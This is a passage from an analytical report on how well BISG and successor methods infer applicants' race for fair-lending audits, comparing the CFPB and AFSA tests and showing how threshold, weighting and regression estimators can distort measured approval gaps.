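Baines and Courchane also summed the BISG probabilities, as the CFPB does. This gave an estimate of 32,415 Black applicants, 41% more than the 23,036 who had reported being Black. The estimates for Hispanic and Asian applicants were only 1% and 4% too high. They accepted that BISG was more accurate than a surname or an address alone, but concluded that regulators' proxy methods were "conceptually flawed in their application" and subject to significant bias.

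AFSA's publicity wrongly compared a detection rate with a probability cut-off. According to Lyon (2014), in *CFPB to Review AFSA Challenge to Disparate Impact Methodology*, the group wrote that the proxy correctly identified African Americans "less than 25% of the time, not 80%". The detection rate, 24%, is the share of Black applicants whom the rule found. The 80% cut-off implies that at least 80% of the people above it should be Black. In AFSA's own study, 78% were. The shortfall is more than two points, because many people above the cut-off have probabilities well over 80%, but it is still much smaller than the gap between 24% and 80%.

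### Why the two tests disagree

Baines and Courchane used a version of the CFPB's method with census tracts, which average about 4,200 residents, instead of block groups, which average about 1,400. Larger areas tend to be more racially mixed, so fewer people get a very high probability and the detection rate drops.

The researchers also kept applicants whose surnames are not on the census list and gave them all the same starting probabilities, including an 11% chance of being Black. Few of these applicants can reach an 80% probability of being Black. In the study's car-loan data, borrowers whose surnames gave them a 10–20% chance of being Black averaged over 80% only in tracts that were at least 70% Black. The CFPB dropped applicants with unlisted surnames, so its detection rates are higher than they would be for all applicants.

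Baines and Courchane also treated joint applications differently from the CFPB, which, by their account, uses the co-applicant's surname only if the main applicant's is not on the surname list. They used the probabilities of whichever applicant had the highest single minority probability. If one applicant has a 5% chance of being Black and the other 25%, the application counts as 25%. This rule tends to raise the minority total, so some of the 41% excess may come from the rule and not from BISG.

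Baines and Courchane suggested that the CFPB had lower error rates because its sample was less diverse, with 6.2% Black applicants against 7.8% in theirs. This can't by itself explain the gap in false discovery rates, because a larger share of Black applicants should lower that rate, other things being equal, and Baines and Courchane's rate was twice the CFPB's.

Without both files, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from these choices and how much from differences between the applicants. Both sides also had a stake in the result, since the CFPB was testing its own enforcement tool and AFSA's members were the target of that tool. But the tests agree on the main points, which are that summing BISG probabilities gives too many Black applicants and too few white ones, and that an 80% cut-off misses most Black applicants.

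### Errors that follow income and credit score

The most damaging part of the AFSA study is its tables of errors by neighbourhood, income and credit score, which have no equivalent in the CFPB's paper. Baines and Courchane found that the errors were far from random.

With an 80% cut-off, BISG missed 98% of Black applicants in tracts that were less than 10% Black, and 1% in tracts that were more than 90% Black. It missed 56% of Black applicants with incomes under $25,000 and 83% of those with incomes over $150,000. The Black applicants it identifies are therefore poorer than Black applicants overall and live in more segregated places.

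The false discovery rate rose with credit scores. Among applicants with scores between 600 and 650, 11% of the people whom the rule labelled as Black were not Black. Among those with scores above 800, 40% were not. BISG uses no financial information, so it gives two people with the same surname and tract the same probability of being Black, whatever their credit scores. If Black applicants are a smaller share of people with high scores, that probability will be too high for high scorers.

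BISG's overcount of Black people also grows when an auditor looks only at loans that a lender made. In the AFSA data, BISG overestimated the Black total by 41% among applicants but by 59% among borrowers, estimating 19,072 Black borrowers when 12,022 had reported being Black. A smaller share of Black applicants than of white applicants got a loan, and BISG's probabilities did not change to reflect this. This complicates audits of loan pricing, since only borrowers have a price to compare.

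### The CFPB's answer on thresholds

The CFPB's defence against the threshold figures is that it does not use thresholds, as its own paper had stated before the AFSA study came out. It said very little about the study itself. In F&I and Showroom's *CFPB Needs a New 'Tool,' Study Finds* (2014), the agency said it had received the report and "will review it carefully". Three months later, five trade groups were still asking for a discussion of the findings, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trade groups urge CFPB to respond to AFSA vehicle sales finance study* (2015). In *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023), AFSA cited the study against newer research that used BISG to look for gaps in car-loan pricing.

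The defence does answer the most quoted numbers, the detection rates of 24% and 39%. Those rates are low because of the cut-off, and an agency that never applies a cut-off does not make that error.

The CFPB's mortgage data also show that some Black applicants have low estimated probabilities of being Black. BISG expected 1,859 Black applicants in the bottom probability band, and there were 1,466. This answers an objection from Baines and Courchane. In their file of 8.2 million car-loan contracts, nearly six million borrowers each had less than a 10% chance of being Black, yet together they added 92,636 to the estimated number of Black borrowers. Baines and Courchane found this absurd because nobody can say which borrowers those 92,636 are. They wanted regulators to leave everyone below 50% out of any calculation of harm, which would have excluded 4,777 Black applicants in the CFPB's sample,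 or 40% of them.

The calibration problem remains even without a cut-off, because the fault is in the probabilities themselves. Summing them directly produced the 20% excess in the CFPB's test and the 41% excess in AFSA's. The AFSA study's one direct test of a lending gap also used the probabilities without a cut-off. Using reported race, Baines and Courchane found that Black mortgage borrowers paid an annual rate 0.14 percentage points higher than white borrowers, before adjusting for credit risk. Using BISG probabilities, they found a gap of 0.26 points on the same loans.

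Thresholds are also harder to avoid when a regulator wants to compensate people. The CFPB's case against Ally counted about 100,000 Black, 125,000 Hispanic and 10,000 Asian borrowers who had paid higher markups, but a sum of probabilities does not identify individual borrowers. Baines and Courchane recommended requiring borrowers to certify their race before receiving money. Without a step like that, someone has to choose a cut-off for the payments, and the detection rate matters again. If accuracy were similar to that in the CFPB's own test, a cut-off of 80% would leave about six in ten of the Black borrowers with nothing.

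## Accuracy in other populations and with newer methods

The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) used the AFSA study in its campaign against the CFPB's method. It objected that people who finance a car are not a cross-section of their ZIP code, and it cited the finding that BISG overestimates the number of Black people by 41%. But the objection undermines that figure, which comes from mortgage applications. If borrowers differ from their neighbours, car buyers may well differ from mortgage applicants too.

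An auditor who doesn't have applicants' reported race has to use error rates measured in a population where race was reported. Some of those rates change with the racial mix of the applicants, which an auditor can partly correct for. Others change with applicants' location, income and age.

### Correcting for a different racial mix

Greengard and Gelman derived a correction for the racial mix so they could apply census-based BISG to registered voters. The same reasoning works for loan applicants.

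Take everyone in the country with a certain surname and address. BISG estimates what share of them belongs to each group. Now assume that all members of a group are equally likely to apply for the loan, whatever their surname and wherever they live. Each group's share of the applicants with that surname and address is then its BISG probability multiplied by its chance of applying, rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. The auditor doesn't need to know the chance of applying itself, only how it compares between groups. If Black people are 12% of adults but 6% of applicants, they apply at half the average rate. The corrected probability is therefore:

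corrected p(r) = p(r) × a(r)/c(r) ÷ Σ [ p(r′) × a(r′)/c(r′) ]

Here p(r) is the BISG probability for group r, a(r) is the group's share of the lender's applicants, and c(r) is its share of adults in the census. The table shows the formula's results for a person whose BISG probabilities are 50% Black and 50% white, using census shares of 12% Black and 67% white.

| Lender's applicants | Black term | White term | Corrected probability of being Black |
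|---|---|---|---|
| 6% Black, 80% white | 0.50 × 6/12 = 0.250 | 0.50 × 80/67 = 0.597 | 30% |
| 25% Black, 55% white | 0.50 × 25/12 = 1.042 | 0.50 × 55/67 = 0.410 | 72% |

An applicant with a given surname and address can thus have a 30% chance of belonging to a particular racial or ethnic group at one lender and a 72% chance at another, while BISG gives 50% for both.

### How well the correction works

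The CFPB's mortgage sample can be used to test this correction. Applicants with a 50–60% estimated probability of being Black had an average probability of 55%. Assuming the remaining 45% was all assigned to white, adjusting for the sample's racial mix (6.2% Black and 83% white) lowers the 55% to 34%. The reported share of Black applicants in this group was 44%, so the correction changes an 11-point overestimate into a 10-point underestimate.

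The correction overshoots because it assumes that Black adults apply for mortgages at about half the average rate in every neighbourhood. BISG already captures part of the national difference through the address, so its probabilities for the whole sample added up to 7.5% Black, not 12%. BISG had therefore accounted for most of the gap between 12% and 6.2% before the correction was applied, and the formula counts that part again.

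An auditor can avoid the double counting by replacing the census shares with BISG's own totals for the sample, 7.5% Black and 80% white. This gives 49% for the same band, which is closer but still too high. One round of rescaling barely changes probabilities near 100%, so those in the middle have to fall further to bring the total down. A better procedure repeats the rescaling until the corrected probabilities add up to the applicants' true racial mix.

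Greengard and Gelman's results for Florida in 2020 are less encouraging. They drew a sample of voters whose racial shares exactly matched those they had put into the formula. Even so, the corrected probabilities overestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters by more than 25% and the number of American Indian voters by more than 100%. When they built BISG's tables from the voter file itself, the estimated statewide totals for both groups were within 1% of the true numbers. Most of the error seems to come from applying census tables to a different population, though the census and the voter file also classify race differently.

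A more basic difficulty for a car lender or card issuer is that the formula requires the racial mix of the applicants, which is one of the things the auditor wanted BISG to estimate. Even for voters, sources differ on the racial mix. In North Carolina in 2020, the Hispanic share of registered voters was 5.2% in a Census Bureau survey and 2.9% in the state's own file.

A lender could survey its customers about their race. LinkedIn did this with its American members, and about 6% have reported theirs. Badrinarayanan and colleagues concluded that results from those members alone do not generalise to the rest, because people who choose to answer differ from those who don't. They did not trust statistical adjustments to remove this bias, so they combined the answers with BISG. An auditor with no survey can at least run the correction for several plausible racial mixes and see whether the conclusion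 about the lender changes.

### Error rates that move with the borrowers

The false discovery rate depends directly on the racial mix, unlike the detection rate and the false positive rate. In the CFPB's sample, the 80% threshold rule correctly identified 39% of Black applicants and wrongly labelled 0.32% of other applicants as Black. The table holds those two rates fixed and changes only the racial mix.

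| Black share of applicants | Correct Black labels per 100,000 applicants | Wrong Black labels | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 780 | 318 | 29% |
| 6.2% | 2,418 | 305 | 11% |
| 25% | 9,750 | 244 | 2% |

A lender with 25% Black applicants may not have a false discovery rate of 2%, because the false positive rate and the detection rate may also change. Whether they do depends largely on where the additional Black applicants come from. If the lender attracts more of the Black residents of the same neighbourhoods, the table is about right. If it opens branches in mostly Black neighbourhoods, it will also gain white applicants who live there, and BISG will give some of them a high probability of being Black. Both the false positive rate and the detection rate will then rise.

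The rates can differ substantially between two samples of the same product. The AFSA study's figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.6% at the 80% threshold, nearly twice the CFPB's, and a detection rate of 24%. Some of that difference comes from how Baines and Courchane ran the method rather than from the borrowers.

In the AFSA study, the 80% rule missed a far larger share of high-earning Black applicants than of lower-earning ones. A lender that offers premium credit cards should therefore expect to identify a far smaller share of its Black applicants than a subprime car lender would, even if Black people make up the same share of applicants at both.

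BISG's accuracy also varies by region. Greengard and Gelman measured how far its probabilities were from the true racial shares for each combination of surname and county, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (a complete miss). With tables from North Carolina's own voter file, the average error in 2020 was 0.12 in the west of the state and 0.30 in the east. A national error rate averages over such differences, so it may not apply to a lender that operates in only a few states.

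Badrinarayanan and colleagues cite research in which BISG was less accurate for younger people, possibly because the census data behind it were old. The surname list assigns the same racial shares to everyone with a given surname, so it will be wrong for young people wherever a surname's racial makeup has changed between generations. The mortgage tests are a poor guide to BISG's accuracy for any lender whose customers are mostly in their twenties.

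### Small-business owners who reported their race

Outside the mortgage market, the best public test uses loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic program of government-backed loans to small businesses. *Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) compared several methods on 267,212 of these loans whose borrowers had reported their own race. The borrowers were 56% white, 24% Black, 9% Hispanic and 8% Asian. The share of Black borrowers was about four times that in the CFPB's mortgage sample.

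Every method Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tried, including BISG, overcounted white owners and undercounted Black ones. In both mortgage tests, by contrast, summing BISG's probabilities overcounted Black applicants. The difference has two likely causes. First, the correction formula implies an undercount when a group's share of borrowers is twice its share of the population, as it was here. Second, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez assigned each owner to the group with the highest probability, and rules that turn probabilities into labels tend to undercount minorities. Their results don't show how much each cause contributed.

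The sample is a small and unusual part of the program's roughly 11.5 million loans. Most owners did not report their race, and the researchers also had to drop borrowers listed under a company name. The file gives the ZIP code of the business, not the owner's home, so location is less informative than it would be for a consumer loan. However, Greenwald and colleagues, who studied approvals of small-business loans, reported similar results with either address.

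### A comparison with half the credit population

Credit bureaus hold far larger files, but without reported race. For *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models*, a paper on the website of the University of Edinburgh's Credit Research Centre, Woodford and McBurnett started with their employer Equifax's January 2020 credit file, which covered about 300 million people. They found addresses through property-tax records, which left about 155 million people and removed most renters. They then kept only the 61 million people who had an ethnicity in a commercial marketing database and a BISG probability of at least 80% for some group.

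| Group BISG assigned at 80% | People labelled | Share with a different group in the commercial data |
|---|---|---|
| White | 49.5 million | 4% |
| Black | 3.4 million | 27% |
| Hispanic | 6.2 million | 5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 2.1 million | 11% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 19,160 | 76% |
| Multiracial | 7,284 | 92% |

At a 50% threshold, the disagreement over Black labels rises to 49%. These figures are much worse than the CFPB's 11% and 27%. A different racial mix cannot explain the difference, because about 6% of people in the matched data were Black in both cases. The figures are close to the 22% and 44% that Baines and Courchane found. Both studies used census tracts, while the CFPB used block groups.

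But the commercial database does not contain reported race either. Woodford and McBurnett acknowledge that its vendor infers ethnicity, and they treat its labels as correct only for the comparison. Of the people BISG labelled Black and the database did not, the database labelled 95% white. If the vendor relies mainly on names, it would label many Black people called Smith or Johnson as white, and BISG would be right about some of them. If the vendor uses names and addresses much as BISG does, the two could also make the same mistakes, and the 4% for white labels would be too low. So the 27% is the rate at which two estimates disagree, and it can't be used as a false discovery rate.

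Woodford and McBurnett conclude that neither source is good enough to study disparate impact in credit scores, and they ask for access to the kind of self-reported data the Federal Reserve once used. Equifax sells credit scores, so it has an interest in how easily others can test them. The request is still reasonable, because researchers can't determine how accurate BISG is from a sample of 61 million people if none of them reported their race.

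### Adding first names

The simplest successor to BISG is Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which Ioan Voicu proposed in 2018. It multiplies in one more term, the share of each group's members who have the person's first name:

p(r | s, f, g) ∝ p(r | s) × p(f | r) × q(g | r)

The symbol ∝ means that the products still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose BISG gives a person a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white, and their first name is three times as common among Black people as among white people. BIFSG then raises the probability that the person is Black to 75%.

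According to Li's *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), first names should help most with Black Americans, who often share surnames with white Americans but are more likely to have distinctive first names. The data on first names are weak, though, because the Census Bureau published no table of them by race until 2026. BIFSG's usual list came instead from 2,663,364 mortgage records with 91,526 different first names, an average of 29 people per name. If Black people were as scarce in those records as in the CFPB's sample, about two of the people with an average name would be Black, which is very little evidence for the names that matter most. Li warns of problems with coverage and accuracy.

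BIFSG also extends the independence assumption to first names, treating them as unrelated to surname or place among people of the same race. But non-Hispanic white people with the surname García are probably more likely than other non-Hispanic white people to be called José. Multiplying the probabilities for the two names as if they were unrelated then counts some of the same evidence twice, which makes the estimated probability of being Hispanic too high.

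### Making the totals match

Greengard and Gelman's replacement for BISG corrects its totals with raking, an old survey technique that rescales a table until its rows and columns add up to known figures. They begin with BISG's estimates of how many people of each race have each surname in each county. They scale these estimates so that the racial totals for the state match a Census Bureau survey of voters, and then so that the number of people with each surname in each county matches the voter file. The second adjustment disturbs the first, so they repeat both until the table matches both sources.

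Because the method uses the actual number of people with each surname in each county, it no longer has to assume that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. The average error in the estimated size of racial groups fell from 10% to 4% in Florida and from 7% to 3% in North Carolina. Calibration also improved, with a measure of cumulative miscalibration for Black voters in Florida falling by more than four fifths.

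Raking hardly changed the estimates for individual surnames and counties. On the 0-to-2 scale, the average error fell from 0.327 to 0.323 in Florida and rose very slightly in North Carolina. Raking helps an auditor who sums probabilities, but it won't identify many more of the Black applicants whom a threshold rule misses.

A lender's application file shows how many applicants in each place have each surname, but not how many applicants belong to each race. A survey of voters cannot provide those racial totals for people seeking car loans.

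### Zeros and missing names

BISG also treats every census count as exact. If the tables show no Black adults in a block group, q(g | Black) is zero, and everyone who lives there gets a 0% probability of being Black. Even a surname such as Washington makes no difference, because BISG multiplies the surname probability by zero. But the count may be wrong, since a Black family may have moved in after the census or the Census Bureau may have altered the count to protect privacy.

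Fully Bayesian versions of BISG treat the census count as an uncertain measurement of the true number. They combine it with a prior expectation of a block group's racial makeup, so a recorded zero becomes a small positive share. A person named Washington then has some estimated chance of being Black even if the census recorded no Black residents in their block group. The adjustment is largest in small areas and for small groups, where a few people can change the count a lot, and it has almost no effect in a large county.

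The same line of research added names from the voter files of six Southern states to the census surname list. According to Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, this substantially reduced the number of people whose names had no match. It could help with applicants like those the CFPB dropped because their surnames were not on the list. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested a version of BISG that includes these added names, so their results are not strictly a test of the CFPB's version.

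### Zest AI's race predictor

Zest AI, a company that sells credit-modelling software to lenders, offers a machine-learning alternative called Zest Race Predictor (ZRP). BISG multiplies probabilities using a fixed formula, whereas ZRP is trained on people whose race is known and learns how to combine names with facts about a neighbourhood. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones. It can therefore learn that a surname is stronger evidence of race in some kinds of neighbourhood than in others, which BISG's independence assumption rules out.

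Zest AI's *It's time for lenders to stop mislabeling millions of Black Americans* reports that the company's method identified Black borrowers "with 23 percent more accuracy than the current method" when it assigned each person to the most likely group. Zest AI's *Improving this algorithm can make lending a lot less racist* reports that an earlier version, a neural network, beat BISG on Florida voter data and that first names add little accuracy. These are a vendor's statements about its own product, and a percentage gain in "accuracy" does not show whether the detection rate rose, the false discovery rate fell, or both.

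### The methods on the same loans

The Paycheck Protection Program test, which is independent of Zest AI, only partly supports the company's claims. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez rated each method by its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of labels that are correct and is low if either is low. For comparison, the CFPB's mortgage figures for Black applicants give an F1 score of 0.54 with an 80% threshold and 0.66 with a 50% threshold. The table ranks the methods from 1 (best) to 6. The last column ranks them by how close each came to the borrowers' overall racial mix.

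| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Overall mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname only | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ZIP code only | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| BISG | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| BIFSG | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| ZRP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| NamePrism | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Adding first names improved accuracy, and BIFSG beat BISG for all four groups. ZRP came closest to the overall racial mix, but its F1 scores were similar to BISG's for most groups and noticeably worse for Asian owners. For Black owners, it came second to BIFSG, which Zest AI had dismissed. The test may understate ZRP's accuracy because the researchers gave it only first names, surnames and ZIP codes, and it can also use middle names and full street addresses. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez also note that Zest AI's own validation found gains over BISG for voters in Alabama and for small-business owners.

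Surnames alone worked best for Hispanic and Asian owners. Adding other information made the labels worse, perhaps partly because the ZIP code was that of the business.

NamePrism did worst overall. This classifier, which more than 170 papers have cited, predicts nationality from names anywhere in the world. It estimated that 83% of the borrowers were white and 3% were Black, and its F1 score for Black owners was about 0.2.

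A method that labels people well may still mismeasure a difference between groups. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared the share of each group that had borrowed from an online "fintech" lender, which was 37% for Black owners, 26% for Hispanic owners, 30% for Asian owners and 9% for white owners. BIFSG was the best method for labelling Black owners, but its estimates showed a higher share for Hispanic owners than for Black owners, when the true share was 11 points lower. BISG, BIFSG and ZRP all reversed the smaller gap between Hispanic and Asian owners. BIRDiE, which adjusts the estimated gap without changing individual labels, gave the most accurate estimate of the gap between Black and white owners but was less accurate for gaps involving Asian owners.

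Researchers have also begun to infer race with large language models not specifically trained for the task, but the comparison did not include any of these models.

### Where the race labels come from

Every method has to learn from people whose race somebody has recorded, and few of those people are loan applicants.

| Method | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| BISG (CFPB version) | Census answers for the whole population |
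| BIFSG | The census; for first names, mortgage applicants or voters in six Southern states |
| Raked BISG | The census and a national survey of voters |
| Fully Bayesian BISG with added names | The census and voters in six Southern states |
| ZRP | Voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina |
| NamePrism | Nationality labels from email and Twitter data |

The newer methods are trained mostly on Southern voter files because only Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina collect voters' race and publish it with their names. These files contain millions of Black and white voters, so a model trained on them should learn those groups well, but they contain few people from other groups. In Greengard and Gelman's figures for 2020, people of Asian or Pacific Islander descent were 6.1% of the American population but 2.1% of Florida's voter file and 1.3% of North Carolina's.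 That scarcity may be why ZRP did poorly for Asian owners.

Voter files also leave out non-citizens, some of whom apply for credit. A California lender with many applicants born in Mexico or China would be using a model trained on few people like them. Testing such a model on another Southern voter file, as Zest AI did with Alabama, gives little evidence of how accurate it would be for those applicants.

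American Indian and multiracial applicants remain the hardest to identify. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez merged them into an "Other" category because some of the methods do not separate them. Raking can make the estimated number of American Indians in a state match a survey, but it does so by rescaling probabilities that were already poor.

A less obvious group that BISG tends to misclassify is Black people in mostly white, well-off neighbourhoods whose names don't suggest their race, because a name and an address can't distinguish them from their white neighbours. In *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, Argyle and Barber (2024) warn that BISG's errors are not spread evenly across the population, and they propose a model with 16 additional political and socioeconomic variables to reduce the bias. An auditor of a lender should hesitate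 to do the same. Income helps predict race, but lenders also use it to decide who gets a loan, so a race proxy that includes income would label applicants partly by the reasons they were approved or rejected.

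## How errors in inferred race become errors in a measured gap

An auditor can measure an approval gap without knowing any particular applicant's race, because the gap depends only on two approval rates. A proxy can mislabel thousands of people and still give both rates correctly, or be fairly accurate and give both badly wrong, depending on whether its mistakes are related to the lender's decisions. For example, BISG tends to miss Black applicants in mostly white, well-off neighbourhoods. If a lender approves those applicants more often than other Black applicants, an auditor who counts only the people labelled as Black will tend to understate the Black approval rate.

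*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two invented lending policies. Both apply to two neighbourhoods with 100 applicants each. The richer neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. An auditor labels everyone by the majority group of their neighbourhood, so 30% of the labels are wrong.

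Under one policy, the lender approves everybody in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true gap is 40 points, but the auditor measures 100. Under the other policy, the lender approves more people in the richer neighbourhood, but within each neighbourhood its approval rate is ten points higher for the disadvantaged group. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor measures 46. The auditor overstates the gap by 60 points under the first policy and 36 under the second, even though the applicants, the labels and the proxy's error rate are the same.

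### Three estimators

There are three common ways to turn race probabilities into approval rates. To keep the symbols simple, suppose every applicant is either Black or white. Let yᵢ be 1 if the lender approved applicant i and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the probability that the applicant is Black.

The threshold estimator labels people with a cut-off c and averages the decisions for each label:

Black rate = Σ yᵢ·1[pᵢ ≥ c] / Σ 1[pᵢ ≥ c]

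The term 1[pᵢ ≥ c] is 1 for applicants who reach the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The white rate is the same average taken over everyone below the cut-off. Chen and colleagues use a variant that leaves out people who do not reach the cut-off for either group.

The weighting estimator counts each applicant towards both groups, in proportion to the probabilities:

Black rate = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

White rate = Σ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

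The regression estimator finds the two rates, b for Black applicants and w for white applicants, that best predict the decisions. It chooses them to minimise the sum of squared errors:

Σ [yᵢ − b·pᵢ − w·(1 − pᵢ)]²

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants, all either Black or white. Each applicant in one half has a 20% probability of being Black, and the lender approves 66% of that half. Each applicant in the other half has an 80% probability, and the lender approves 54% of them. The probabilities are well calibrated, so 200 people in the first half and 800 in the second are Black, for a total of 1,000 Black applicants and 1,000 white ones.

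With an 80% cut-off, the threshold estimator compares the two halves. The weighting estimator gives a Black rate of (0.2 × 660 + 0.8 × 540) / 1,000, or 56.4%. For the regression estimator, the approval rate falls 12 points when the probability of being Black rises 60 points, so it would fall 20 points over a rise of 100. Extending the line to 0% and 100% gives approval rates of 70% and 50%.

| Estimator | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Approval gap | Adverse impact ratio |
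|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 56.4% | 63.6% | 7.2 points | 0.89 |
| Threshold at 80% | 54% | 66% | 12 points | 0.82 |
| Regression | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 0.71 |

The choice of estimator nearly triples the measured gap, and only the regression estimate falls below the usual warning line of 0.8. The CFPB's 2014 paper did not explain how the agency calculated a gap from its race probabilities. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) says Zhang assumed that the agency used them as variables in a regression.

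### Two lenders with identical records

Each extreme answer is correct for some lender. Lender A approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, regardless of name or address. Lender B approves 66% of one half of the applicants and 54% of the other half, with the same rate for Black and white applicants within each half.

| Applicants | Number | Approved by lender A | Approved by lender B |
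|---|---|---|---|
| Black, in the 20% half | 200 | 100 | 132 |
| White, in the 20% half | 800 | 560 | 528 |
| Black, in the 80% half | 800 | 400 | 432 |
| White, in the 80% half | 200 | 140 | 108 |
| All Black applicants | 1,000 | 500 | 564 |
| All white applicants | 1,000 | 700 | 636 |

Both lenders approve 660 people in the 20% half and 540 in the 80% half. Without race on file, their records are identical, but the true gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points at lender A and 7.2 at lender B. The regression estimator gives the correct gap for lender A, where approval depends on race but not on name or address within a race. The weighting estimator gives the correct gap for lender B, where approval depends only on the information in the proxy.

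More data would not help the auditor choose between the two estimates. With 2,000 applicants, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for the weighting gap and 7 points for the regression gap. With two million applicants, both margins would almost vanish, but the estimates would still be 7.2 and 20. A narrow margin covers only sampling error, not the much larger error that a wrong assumption would cause.

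The threshold estimator is wrong for both lenders. It swaps two groups of 200 people, counting the white applicants in the 80% half as Black and the Black applicants in the 20% half as white. The swap would not change the measured gap if the lender approved equal numbers from each group. Lender A approves 140 of those white applicants and 100 of those Black applicants, so the estimator overstates the Black approval rate and finds too small a gap. Lender B approves 108 and 132 respectively, so the estimator finds too large a gap.

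### The error in the weighting estimator

Chen and colleagues proved a simple formula for the weighting estimator's error in a very large sample, assuming that the probabilities are accurate. For a group u:

estimated rate − true rate = − E[ Cov(1[A = u], Y | Z) ] / P(A = u)

Here A is the applicant's race, Y is the decision, and Z is the information the proxy uses, such as surname and address. The covariance measures whether members of group u are approved more or less often than other applicants with the same surname and address. E averages this covariance over all applicants, and P(A = u) is the share of applicants who belong to group u.

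The proof compares the numerator of the weighting fraction with that of the true approval rate. In a large sample, the first approaches the average of P(A = u | Z) × P(Y = 1 | Z), the chance of belonging to the group multiplied by the chance of approval. The second is the average chance that an applicant both belongs to the group and is approved. At each value of Z, these differ by the covariance between group membership and approval. Averaging that covariance over applicants and dividing by the group's share of applicants gives the formula.

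At lender A, 10% of applicants in the 20% half are both Black and approved. If race and approval were unrelated within that half, the share would be 0.20 × 0.66, or 13.2%, so the covariance is −0.032. The covariance is the same in the 80% half, where the corresponding figures are 40% and 43.2%. Dividing it by the Black share of applicants, 0.5, and reversing the sign gives an error of +6.4 points, the difference between the estimated Black approval rate of 56.4% and the true rate of 50%. The estimated white rate is 6.4 points too low for the same reason.

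Because of the minus sign, weighting understates the gap whenever the lender approves white applicants more often than Black applicants with the same surname and address. Lender A approves Black applicants less often, so an approved applicant in the 20% half of its file is less than 20% likely to be Black, but the weighting estimator still assigns 20% of that approval to the Black group. This is also why BISG overcounted Black people more among borrowers than among applicants in Baines and Courchane's mortgage file. Weighting overstates the gap if the lender favours Black applicants over their white neighbours, as in Chen and colleagues' second invented policy.

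How much the gap shrinks depends on the proxy. For two groups and well-calibrated probabilities, the weighting gap equals the regression gap multiplied by the square of the correlation between the probabilities and reported race. In the example, the correlation is 0.6, so the weighting gap is 0.36 × 20 = 7.2. The CFPB's mortgage test found a correlation of 0.70 for Black applicants, so weighting would give roughly half the regression gap between Black applicants and everyone else. This estimate is approximate because BISG's probabilities were not well calibrated in that test, but it shows that the two estimators can differ widely even when the proxy's AUC is 0.95.

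*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for any number of groups. Among people in the same place, the two estimators agree only if the proxy separates the groups perfectly or the weighting estimator shows no difference between the groups. They will therefore almost never agree, so an auditor cannot use agreement between them as a routine check.

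### The error in the threshold estimator

Chen and colleagues' formula for the threshold estimator is more complicated because two kinds of difference affect the estimate. A lender may treat people of different races differently within the same neighbourhood, and it may treat people of the same race differently in different neighbourhoods. The threshold rule understates the gap at lender A, which has only the first kind of difference, and overstates it at lender B, which has only the second. Real lenders are likely to have both, so the errors partly cancel, but the auditor cannot observe by how much.

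A high cut-off gives more weight to differences between neighbourhoods, because it leaves out many members of the group who live in mixed areas. Chen and colleagues therefore expect the threshold estimator to overstate the gap more often than not in a segregated country where mostly Black areas are also poorer. They also warn that a lower cut-off may appear to work better only because the two errors happen to offset each other. The errors could stop offsetting each other at another lender.

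### When the regression estimator is right

The regression estimator allows race to affect approval directly, but it needs other assumptions. Fisher and colleagues at the company Stratyfy set out the main ones. The race probabilities must be well calibrated. Among people of the same race, approval must be unrelated to surname and address. The probabilities must also vary enough to separate the groups, because an auditor can learn nothing about race from applicants who all have the same probabilities.

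Their proof has three steps.

1. Split the approval rate of people with the same surname and address by race: P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | r, Z) × P(r | Z), where the sum runs over the racial groups r.
2. Since surname and address make no difference within a race, replace P(Y = 1 | r, Z) with βᵣ, the group's overall approval rate.
3. Since the probabilities are calibrated, replace P(r | Z) with the proxy probability pᵣ. This gives P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ βᵣpᵣ.

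The approval rate is then a linear function of the race probabilities, with the groups' true approval rates as its coefficients. Least-squares regression estimates these coefficients.

An auditor can catch some violations by plotting approval rates against the probabilities and checking whether they follow a straight line. The example has only two values of the probability, so a line always fits. With ten bands, a clear curve would mean that at least one assumption is false. An estimated approval rate below 0% or above 100% would mean the same. For Chen and colleagues' first invented policy, where the lender approves everyone in one neighbourhood and rejects everyone in the other, regression gives approval rates of 175% and −75%. Passing both checks does not prove that the assumptions hold. Lender B's records pass both, yet regression overstates its gap by 12.8 points.

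Calibration errors don't always matter this much. In the CFPB's mortgage test, people with a BISG probability of about 20% were roughly 14% Black, and those with a probability of about 80% were roughly 75% Black. If those were the true shares in the example, a lender like A would have a true gap of 19.7 points instead of 20, and a lender like B would have 7.4 instead of 7.2. Errors matter more when they change the difference between the two probabilities. If the 80% half were really 60% Black and the other half were still 20% Black, a lender like A would have a true gap of 30 points.

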